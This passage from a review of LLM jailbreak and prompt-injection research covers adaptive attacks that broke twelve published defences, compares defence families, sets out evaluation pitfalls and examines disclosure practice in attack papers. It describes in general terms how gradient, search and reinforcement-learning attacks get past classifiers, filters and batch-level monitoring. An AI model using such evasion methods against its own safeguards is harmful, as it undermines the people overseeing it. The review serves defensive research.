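| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| | Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
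| | Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| | Safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| | Message marked as data | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

Checking the reply helped more than adding a second protection to the prompt. On Qwen, the two prompt protections together let through 18.3% of the fixed attacks, only slightly better than one alone. Adding the check on the reply cut this to 9.7%. However, the model checks its own replies, so the defence depends on how well it detects harm. This may be why the defence worked much better on Llama than on Qwen.

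These results apply to an open-weight model hosted by someone else, because the attacker could only send prompts and read replies. A person who downloads the model can run it without the extra layers. In this test, that would raise the success rate of the same ten-try attack from 45.0% to 74.3% on Qwen and from 11.7% to 47.7% on Llama. Access to the weights also allows stronger attacks, so even these figures understate the problem.

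Monitoring and bans don't work against someone running a private copy of the model. Retraining also helps less, because the provider can release a better version but can't recall the copies people already have. Davies reports much less progress on models whose weights attackers can alter than on closed ones.

A private copy probably helps an attacker prepare for a closed service more if it closely resembles the target. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that beat their defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama behind the same defence, where only 7% worked. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues prepared on a substitute pipeline had a 33% success rate against the target.

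## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

In most of the tests described so far, the defence's developers chose the attacks. When independent researchers have redesigned attacks to target a particular defence, the defence has usually failed. The main exceptions are the layered safeguards on a few commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks in 2026. That result doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks.

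### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest test of this kind comes from Nasr and colleagues, a group drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had originally claimed near-zero attack success. They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient-based:** ordinary GCG, which they ran against only one defence.
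- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model without safety training, which received the methods section of the paper describing each defence and learned from its scores.
- **Search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, which revised earlier attempts using feedback from the defended system, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human:** more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Against each defence, they ran only those of the four attacks that they thought most likely to work. The defences fall into four families. Protective prompts add instructions to the input, training changes the model, detectors are separate models that flag suspicious text, and hidden checks depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

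| Family | Defence | Aimed at | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| | Robust Prompt Optimization | Jailbreaks | Low in developers' tests | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Low in developers' tests | 100% |
| | StruQ | Prompt injection | Low in developers' tests | 100% |
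| | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Near zero | Over 80% |
| | MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, the detectors and MELON are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that an attacker has altered. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 30% of the time and the search succeeded every time. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any defence, so a developer who added a useless defence and tested it on those attacks could have reported a perfect score. The search succeeded against the undefended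 GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time.

Only two of the twelve results concern jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers and on 98% against Robust Prompt Optimization, where GCG succeeded on 96%. These results are strong evidence against those two defences, but the other ten are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The human competition tested only prompt injections.

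The results also depend on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts add no robustness, which is hard to reconcile with Spotlighting's effect on this model. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible because their search varied a lot between runs and they ran it only once per scenario.

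People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each scenario, but the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on only 75%.

### Training on fixed attacks

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of training-based defences to the use of attacks prepared in advance, which leaves an attacker free to look for different ones. Earlier research on image classifiers found the same problem. Adversarial training gave those classifiers meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks against the current model during training, and it protected only against the kind of attack it searched for.

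The evidence on language models is similar. MixAT became noticeably weaker when its developers prepared the attacks in advance, and CAT stopped most GCG prompts but did much less against PAIR. However, none of the twelve defences was a model trained like R2D2, CAT or MixAT, so we can't tell from the 2025 results how those would fare. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective, and an attack using reinforcement learning got past it.

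The explanation fits circuit breakers less well, because their training targets activations for harmful text rather than particular attack prompts. The 100% result suggests that an attacker can reach a harmful answer in ways this training doesn't disrupt, but the result doesn't show what those ways are.

The researchers judge detectors less harshly, calling them "useful—but limited". Detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. They fail against a determined attacker because many successful injections look like ordinary office messages, and a detector strict enough to catch them would block a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, raised the median number of queries before a first success on Gemini from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The search had access to each detector's confidence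 score. A real service could hide that score, but the UK AI Security Institute's attack worked without one.

### Replies and later defences

None of the developers of the twelve defences appears to have published a reply. An earlier dispute over circuit breakers gives some idea of what they might say. In July 2024, days after their code came out, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that the method had raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5%, and that the model was moderately vulnerable when the attacker aimed for a different opening to the model's reply. A commenter objected that the experimenters had chosen the opening using one request and then tested it on the same request. A developer could also easily train against such openings.

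The later HarmBench result mostly settles whether circuit breakers can be broken, but not how much harder they make an attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set that question aside. They consider a defence insecure if a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it. That is the right standard for a model whose weights are public, since the attacker can work undisturbed. It is less clearly right for a hosted service, where a defence that makes an attacker send a hundred times as many queries also gives the provider a hundred times as many chances to notice the attack.

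Several later papers have adopted stronger tests, mostly for prompt injection. *SpanGuard* (2026) describes a defence that divides retrieved text into blocks and judges each one separately. Two search attacks modelled on those of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 12.9% and 0.0% of the time. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack against the finished version of SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents. Attack success fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy risks, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on the agent's specification. The attacker had just three rounds of refinement, so these success rates are probably underestimates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker who knows the defence up to ten rounds, which is better but still far short of 800 queries.

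A more promising approach limits what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. Some systems plan their actions before they see any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because an injection was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, though they note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that injected text can't authorise an action in its system, and no adaptive attacker succeeded in a small test of 30 scenarios with a budget of ten. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, nobody knew whether defences that check an agent's actions would withstand a strong optimised attack.

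This approach is hard to apply to jailbreaks. The harmful result is usually the text of the answer, so there may be no separate action to forbid.

### How can a strong attack be easy to stop?

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models and tested them against eight defences. They found that some of the most successful attacks were easy to stop, which at first seems to contradict the findings above. The figures below are from an earlier version of the paper, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), which covered eight models. Prompt-Guard is a small detector that reads only the prompt. LAA is the random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, and DrAttack splits a request into less obvious parts.

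| Attack | Starts from a known jailbreak? | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 85% | Near 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | Near 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | No | 61% | 53% | 17% |
| TAP | No | 64% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | No | 62% | 55% | 34% |

The three attacks that Prompt-Guard stopped all start from jailbreaks that people had already written, and their finished prompts still resemble those jailbreaks. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack don't start from existing jailbreaks, so their prompts share fewer features that a detector could recognise. GCG doesn't either, but its success rate fell from 57% to 2% with all eight defences, probably because its unreadable suffixes are easy to catch in other ways.

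Yet the 2025 search used by Nasr and colleagues beat PromptGuard, apparently a later version of the detector Chu and colleagues tested, 94% of the time on Gemini. Part of the difference may be that Nasr and colleagues tested injections instead of jailbreaks. More importantly, their search could try something else whenever the detector blocked an attempt, while Chu and colleagues measured how many prompts from existing attacks got past each defence.

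In symbols, let $S(x)$ be 1 if prompt $x$ gets a harmful answer from the model and 0 otherwise, and let $D(x)$ be 1 if the defence blocks it. A test with prompts from a fixed attack $A$ estimates the first quantity below, while an adaptive attacker tries to reach the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[S(x)(1-D(x))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x\; S(x)(1-D(x))$$

A fixed collection of attacks can have a success rate of zero against a defence while an attacker who adapts to it has a success rate of 1, because the attacker needs only one working prompt outside the collection. A provider needs to know both rates. The first indicates how well the defence stops people who copy published attacks, who may well be the majority, and the second indicates how well it stops the few who will work to get round it.

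### What repeated tries do to a low success rate

A defence can look excellent on a single try and still give way to persistence. At a 1% chance of success per independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and more than a 99% chance in 500. Cutting the success rate per try from 10% to 1% therefore doesn't stop a persistent attacker, but it raises the average number of tries needed from 10 to 100.

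Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success. Suppose the 1% is an average over requests, and the attack never works on half of them but works 2% of the time on the other half. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of requests, instead of the 63% the formula gives. But an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts.

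The calculation also shows that a very high adaptive success rate can come from a low success rate per try. The reinforcement learning attacker gets 32 sessions of five tries, or 160 tries per request. If one success was enough to count a request as broken, a 98% success rate would require only about a 2.4% chance of success per try, assuming the tries are independent. That per-try rate matters little to an attacker with unlimited tries, but it should matter to a provider that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests.

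Prompt-injection benchmarks also make defences look stronger when the attacker can't adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacker respond to a defender's earlier answers over several rounds. The attack success rate in the first round alone was 0% to 1%, which would make almost any defender look safe.

### Why published numbers are hard to compare

A success rate also depends on the judge, which can matter even more than the number of tries. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own large experiment, ran HarmBench's judge twice on the same saved answers. The judge marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful when the task was described using the attacker's disguised prompt, but 3% to 18% when it was described using the original harmful request.

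Chu and colleagues compared automatic judging methods with human labels on 640 answers. Searching for refusal phrases matched the human labels 76% of the time, and asking a model for a single verdict matched them 67% of the time. Asking three separate questions about each answer raised agreement to 95%.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look better than it is. MAGIC runs a similar risk because it uses one model as both judge and source of rewards. A strong attack can also fool both the target and the judge, in which case the test records the attack as having failed.

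Computing budgets vary just as widely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compare GCG's 256,000 evaluations per prompt with PAIR's default of at most 60 replies from the target. With GCG alone, reasonable variations in formatting, numerical precision and token filtering produced success rates between 71% and 85% on Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

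If an attack uses a helper model, the choice of helper is also part of the attack budget. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper in one attack on Qwen3-8B, and the attack's success rate rose from 27% to 61%.

Datasets are often too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. Many adversarial training results in this field use only 40 requests. By the same method, two successes on 40 requests, a rate of 5%, give an interval of roughly 0.6% to 17%, so the difference between defences with attack success rates of 5% and 12.5% may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues also found that some key results for deliberative alignment would be statistically inconclusive on public datasets alone.

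The content of the requests also affects how to interpret an attack success rate. The dataset of Chu and colleagues includes political campaigning and adult content, which many models will help with anyway. Plain requests succeeded 41% of the time on average, and 94% of the time in the category for failing to disclose the use of AI. A 60% attack success rate on such a dataset is much less alarming than the same rate on requests about weapons.

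A model can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't understand the attacks. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but to only 25% on average under attack, partly because it couldn't follow some of the disguised requests. A more capable model with the same safety training might have understood them and complied.

Finally, an attack success rate is of little use without a measure of over-refusal. The simple output filter in the same experiment cut attack success on six commercial models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points. Over-refusal is also hard to measure. According to Beyer and colleagues, the datasets with clearly harmless requests are small, and the larger ones contain requests that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse.

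Rando and colleagues doubt that better habits alone will solve these problems. Image researchers could agree that an attacker may change each pixel by a small, fixed amount, but nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer or of the prompts an attacker may use. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with exact definitions, as the "purple" test did. They acknowledge the opposing view that imperfect, layered protection may be good enough in practice.

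### The defence families compared

The table gives the most demanding published test for each family of defences. Percentages are attack success rates unless noted otherwise. They come from different models, judges and budgets, so they aren't a basis for ranking the families. In the first three rows, the attacks weren't redesigned for the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

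| Defence family | What it stops | Strongest test so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Most plain harmful requests | Up to 20 past-tense rewordings: 88% on GPT-4o | Fixing this on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised refusals of borderline requests from 3% to 22% |
| Adversarial training with gradient-found attacks | Most GCG prompts, and most PAIR prompts if training includes rewritten requests | Diffusion-generated prompts: 88% against CAT, 77% against MixAT | Llama 3 8B answered fewer than half of XSTest's harmless requests |
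| Training against a learned attacker | Many GCG and PAIR prompts, and most prompt injections in OpenAI's tests | Ten multi-turn strategies: 85% against MAGIC | More training compute, and weaker mathematics in some models |
| Circuit breakers | Standard attacks in the developers' tests | Reinforcement learning by Nasr and colleagues: 100% | One fine-tuning run, with refusals of harmless prompts up from 4% to 38.5% |
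| Optimised protective prompt | Fixed attacks in the developers' tests | Reinforcement learning by Nasr and colleagues: 98% | A few tokens per request, and 7 points lower on a test of following instructions |
| Perplexity filter | GCG's unreadable suffixes | More natural suffixes: 76%, compared with 77% unfiltered | Very little compute, but 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions flagged |
| Random changes to the prompt (SmoothLLM) | GCG suffixes | PAIR: success only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 | Up to 20 replies per request |
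| Activation detectors | Most GCG prompts and some fluent ones | Redesigned attacks: 53% against JBShield, and 7% to 17% against RTV and MTK in their developers' own tests | Little compute, but false alarms on about 5% of prompts |
| Trained classifiers | Nearly all jailbreaks that people write by hand | The UK institute's automated search: got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers after 660,000 and 800,000 queries, without bans | About 1% more compute and 0.05% of traffic refused in Anthropic's 2026 version, which the institute may not have tested |
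| Linking related queries | Searches that don't expect it | Redesigned searches: 97% to 100%, without bans | Harmless requests blocked rose from 0.35% to 3.5% |

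## What do attack papers say about mitigation, and what do they leave out?

Much of the evidence that defences fail comes from papers that present attacks. One complaint is that these papers say little about how to counter what they find, and that seems fair for many recent papers on automated jailbreaks. Several test existing defences, but mainly to show how strong the attack is. Few propose a remedy and measure how well it works, though some do much more. The best survey of the area didn't count proposed mitigations directly, so it isn't clear how many papers leave them out.

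### A survey of 80 papers

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examines 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. It checks whether researchers in this area follow the norms of ordinary computer security, such as limiting potential harm from their work and warning the affected company before publishing.

They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics, for "security" together with terms for common kinds of attack. They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. Of the 80 papers in the sample, 60 date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. A separate citation search found about 200 security papers in the same conferences and journals, including 70 of the 80, so the sample covers a good part of that literature.

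The researchers then coded each paper by hand. They checked whether it discussed ethics by looking for an ethics section, then reading the parts where such a discussion usually appears, and finally searching the text for "ethic". They checked in much the same way for coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developer about a weakness and giving them time to fix it before publishing.

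Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers, and no paper reported coordinated disclosure. They found no usable code for 36% of the papers, either because the researchers hadn't released any or because the link was broken or the repository empty. These groups overlap. They consider missing code a problem because criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack, while defenders often can't.

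Their appendix lists the coding of every paper, which gives the following breakdown.

| Main contribution | Papers | No discussion of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 44 | 21 (48%) |
| Defence | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Both | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Papers that presented an attack were somewhat more likely to discuss ethics than papers that presented only a defence. The rate was lower for adversarial attacks, which alter a model's input and are the category closest to jailbreaks. Of the 24 papers that presented one, 14 did not discuss ethics.

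The last row of the table is the survey's closest equivalent to a count of mitigations. Of the 50 papers that presented an attack, six (12%) also presented a defence. The true share is probably higher, because Lent and colleagues coded the main contribution from the title and abstract alone, so they would have missed a defence that appeared only in a paper's later sections. The ethics figures don't show how many papers proposed a remedy, because a paper can discuss ethics without proposing one.

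The survey has other limits as evidence about jailbreaks. Thirty-three of its papers concern backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training, and 14 concern recovering private text from a model's internal data. Many of the target models were older, freely available ones such as Google's BERT, which may partly explain why nobody reported contacting a company. The survey would also miss any team that contacted a company but didn't mention it in the paper. It stops in 2024 and leaves out preprints, and Lent and colleagues give the GCG paper as an example of the work this excludes.

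### Eleven attack papers compared

The table below compares eleven individual papers to show what the survey doesn't count. It includes the GCG paper for historical context, and the UK AI Security Institute's paper because it combines a specific recommendation with disclosure before publication. The other nine are papers from 2025 and 2026 on automated attacks that came up in full-text searches of arXiv, a preprint server.

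Three of the nine papers use gradients. *TAO-Attack* (2026) builds on GCG, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) investigates why some GCG suffixes work on many requests, and Derya and Sunar attack the detector JBShield. Two others, *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) and *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), study policy-based attacks. The remaining four cover other kinds of automated attack: *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) and *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026).

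The comparison is based on passages about defences, limitations and ethics. A dash means the point is unclear from those passages; the researchers may still have acted on it.

| Paper | Tests existing defences | Proposes a mitigation | Measures it | Reports over-refusal | Tells developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (GCG) | No | Raises adversarial training as a question | No | No | Yes, before publication |
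| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, two commercial systems | Yes, batch-level monitoring | No | No | Yes, at least six weeks before publication |
| *TAO-Attack* | Yes, four | No | No | No | Not mentioned |
| *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* | – | Yes, weakening the suffix's influence | Yes | Only general usefulness | – |
| Derya and Sunar | Yes, JBShield | Yes, a new detector | Yes | Yes, as false alarms | – |
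| *Jailbreak-R1* | – | Mentions safety classifiers | – | – | – |
| *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* | – | None in its impact statement | – | – | Not mentioned; open-weight models only |
| *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* | Yes, three | – | – | – | – |
| *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | Yes, several | – | – | Sets one filter to avoid false alarms | – |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | Yes, several | Offers its defence tests as guidance | – | – | Stresses disclosure but names no recipient |
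| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Yes, several | Yes, guidelines for defenders | – | – | Yes, four developers |

This sample can show which gaps occur and what they look like, but not how common they are across the field. It is small, a search engine's ranking is not a random draw, and two of the papers were chosen for their content.

### Defences tested to show that they fail

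Seven of the eleven papers test existing defences, but the tests are often designed to compare attacks, which makes them less informative for defenders.

*TAO-Attack*, for example, has an appendix that compares its attack with an earlier one, I-GCG, against four defences. PAT and Robust Prompt Optimization add protective text to the prompt, while CAA and SCANS adjust the model's activations as it answers.

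| Defence | What the test measures | No attack | I-GCG | TAO-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | Attack success | – | 60% | 80% |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | Attack success | – | 86% | 92% |
| CAA | Probability of choosing the safe option | 99% | 90% | 41% |
| SCANS | Refusal rate | 94% | 4% | 0% |

The new attack did better in every row, which is what the researchers set out to test. A developer choosing a defence would also need to know whether it helps, but the tests of PAT and Robust Prompt Optimization don't show this because they include no result for the same model without the defence. The CAA test uses multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the unsafe option hasn't necessarily written anything harmful.

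The SCANS test checks only for stock refusal phrases, while the paper's main experiments add checks by GPT-4 and by a person. None of the four tests includes harmless requests, even though a defence's value depends on how many of those it blocks.

The paper describes its tests of CAA and SCANS as an "adaptive-defense" setting, but the tests reused a suffix optimised on another model, Vicuna, and the attack was not redesigned for either defence. The SCANS result is quite damaging, since even an attack that took no account of the defence reduced refusals to zero. Readers have to work this out from the set-up.

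*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* also treats defences mainly as a test of the attack. Its section "Resiliency against Defenses" covers a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard. This section is more useful to a defender because it attributes the failures of the filter and SmoothLLM to the attack's fluent prompts, which suggests that a check has to judge the request itself.

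How researchers set up a defence can also make it look less effective or less disruptive than it would be in use. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, the perplexity filter blocks a prompt only if its perplexity is higher than that of every plain harmful request in the test. The researchers chose this threshold to avoid false alarms on natural requests, but it guarantees that the filter lets through all of those harmful requests, which a provider would want to stop.

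Readers cannot tell from the threshold how many ordinary users the filter would turn away. The threshold also depends entirely on one extreme example. Short prompts often have very high perplexity, so a single oddly worded request could raise the threshold and make the filter much easier for every attack to pass.

### General calls for better defences

Attack papers often give advice on mitigation that is too general to act on. *TAO-Attack* concludes that its findings "highlight the urgency of developing stronger and more principled defenses", without saying what such a defence would do. The paper leaves it to future work to explore how its analysis could guide defences. Its short ethics statement says that exposing vulnerabilities should inform stronger defences, but doesn't mention a specific one.

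The impact statement of *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* makes a similar argument, that more robust defences require rigorous and open study of attacks. This may well be true of research as a whole, since R2D2 could not have trained on GCG if nobody had published it. But the argument justifies studying attacks without giving developers a defence to try. The researchers do try to limit misuse by testing only open-weight models, reporting results in aggregate and leaving out the prompts that worked.

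Some abstracts don't mention mitigation at all. The abstract of *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the search makes several GCG-based attacks faster and more successful. The abstract of *Red-TTT* (2026) describes a policy-based attacker that keeps learning while it works on a single request, which raised average attack success from 55.9% to 72.4%. Under the survey's coding rule, both would count as attack papers regardless of what the rest of the paper contains.

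According to the *Red-TTT* abstract, the attack reached 72.4% with only 120 samples per request. The UK institute's search took hundreds of thousands of queries, so a provider that relies on noticing repeated attempts would need to notice an attack like Red-TTT much sooner. Attack papers often include facts like this, and a sentence or two about what they imply for query limits or account bans would make them easier for defenders to use.

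### Remedies named but not tried

Some papers name a remedy but don't pursue it. The GCG paper set this pattern in 2023, when Zou and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether training a model on attacks like theirs would make it resistant and whether it would remain as capable. Mazeika and colleagues took up the first question with R2D2 the following year, and later tests of that model showed how much over-refusal could come with the added resistance.

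Zou and colleagues were more pessimistic about filters that screen the prompt. They argued that such detectors had always failed in image recognition, and that an attacker could just as easily target the filter and the model together. Fluent attacks later succeeded against perplexity filters, which partly justified the pessimism. But the original paper didn't test a filter, and a brief test would have shown developers that a check requiring very little compute stopped the attack as published.

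*Jailbreak-R1* mentions a possible remedy only briefly. Its attacker had the highest average success rate in the paper's comparison, at 65.2%, compared with 52.3% for the next-best method from earlier work. The paper lists as a limitation that the attack's prompts "are easily detected and recognized by safety classifiers". This could be one of the paper's most useful findings for defenders, but the remark doesn't name a classifier or give a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

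The classifiers' success against this attack might not last either. The attacker was rewarded without having to get past a separate safety classifier, so its training gave it little incentive to evade one. Nasr and colleagues' search, which did get feedback from the defended system, beat all four detectors it faced. Claims that classifiers catch an attack should therefore be tested against an attacker that can adapt to them.

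The UK institute's recommendation of batch-level monitoring is much more specific, so a provider knows what to build. The recommendation follows directly from how the attack works, because the search sets off so many flags.

The institute didn't test such a monitor, however. In a later test by Sabolić and colleagues, one version stopped the original search but not redesigned searches. This shows how much can depend on details a recommendation leaves open, such as what the monitor compares and what happens to an account it flags.

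The institute's paper also reports three preliminary findings from Anthropic, which had reproduced the attack. Classifiers that read a model's activations may be harder to attack this way than classifiers that read text. Training a classifier on successful attack strings may help it recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may give a provider some protection, even if the attack can beat each of them separately. Other developers could try these measures, but the paper gives no figures for any of them.

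### Papers that test a remedy

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* goes further by using an explanation of the attack to build a defence and then measuring the result. A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that mark where the reply begins. The model gathers information from the rest of the prompt into those tokens before it writes. The paper reports that a GCG suffix dominates this step and crowds out the harmful request. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate it more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model.

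Their defence weakens the strongest of these influences. It ranks all the contributions that the user's text makes to the formatting tokens, takes the top 1%, and replaces each contribution $Y$ with

$$Y'=\beta Y$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1, so only a tenth of each remains. The method needs no training, and it doesn't need to know whether the prompt contains a suffix or where one begins. The researchers tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts, and checked the models' usefulness with AlpacaEval, which grades answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

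| Model | GCG success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

This is a large reduction for a small loss of usefulness, although neither usefulness test is designed to detect over-refusal. The text puts the reduction at a factor of 2.5 to 10, but the published figures support only 2.5 to 6.4. The attack prompts also came from searches that didn't take the defence into account. An attacker who knew about it might look for suffixes that spread their influence more thinly, so the results are best read as showing what the defence does to existing GCG prompts.

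The same explanation also helps attackers. By rewarding suffixes for dominating the formatting tokens, the researchers raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. Publishing the attack and the mitigation together at least gives developers who learn of the stronger attack something to try against it.

Derya and Sunar come closest to a full account, because they measured the false alarms of their replacement for JBShield and then attacked it themselves. Their paper also gives enough detail for readers to notice the possible mistake in its printed objective, which they could not do with a general call for better defences.

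### Who tells the developers

Coordinated disclosure can help developers even when a paper proposes no remedy, because it gives them time to look for one. An early example is GCG, which Zou and colleagues disclosed to the organisations behind the closed models before publishing in 2023. They expected the examples printed in the paper to stop working, but doubted that anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness. Both expectations have held up reasonably well. GCG suffixes later had little success against GPT-4o, while other automated attacks continued to work on commercial models.

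The UK institute disclosed its attack to Anthropic and OpenAI at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and began work on countermeasures. They also checked some of the institute's claims. Anthropic, for example, confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against its classifiers under the same conditions.

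The institute then withheld its code, important details of the algorithm, and all the strings that had worked against the commercial systems. To test whether these omissions mattered, it watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and found that they would need to do substantial further research. This was unusually careful, because researchers who withhold details rarely have evidence that doing so slows anyone down.

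The institute gave several reasons for publishing. The attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, so a single patch wouldn't remove it. Sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. Developers other than the two the institute had contacted also needed to know that checking one exchange at a time wasn't enough.

Few academic groups could follow this example in full, because they don't have the institute's working relationship with the companies, but telling developers about an attack doesn't require such a close one. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* describes an attack that the researchers disclosed in technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, about five months before the paper appeared. Unlike the institute, they also provide a database of attack features and prompt templates. *TAO-Attack*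 comes with public code, and its ethics statement doesn't mention contacting anyone, although the researchers tested models from OpenAI and Google. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on at most 8% for the three newer models.

The ethics statement in *Diagnose Before You Refine* acknowledges that releasing prompts or code could help attackers and emphasises responsible disclosure, but it doesn't say whether the researchers told any developer. By contrast, *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, states that nobody notified Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models it tested, because the successful prompts used widely known ways of framing a request and revealed no new technical weakness. Readers can judge that reason for themselves, and can disagree with it, since a developer might still want to know which familiar tricks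 work on its current model.

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and stating in the paper that this happened. By that standard even the institute's minimum of six weeks is a little short. They also explain why the practice is harder to follow here than in ordinary software security:

- A software company can often fix a flaw by changing some code. A weakness in a language model may require expensive retraining, and there may be no complete fix.
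- An open-weight model may have no one actively maintaining it. Lent and colleagues suggest contacting the developer or the platform that hosts the model anyway.
- Reviewers expect researchers to test many models, but each disclosure takes personal contact with a different organisation.

The last of these is especially a problem for automated attacks, because a program can try the same prompts on a dozen models in an afternoon. Testing each additional model makes the paper's results more convincing but adds another developer to contact.

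## Should attack papers propose mitigations, and what would a useful account contain?

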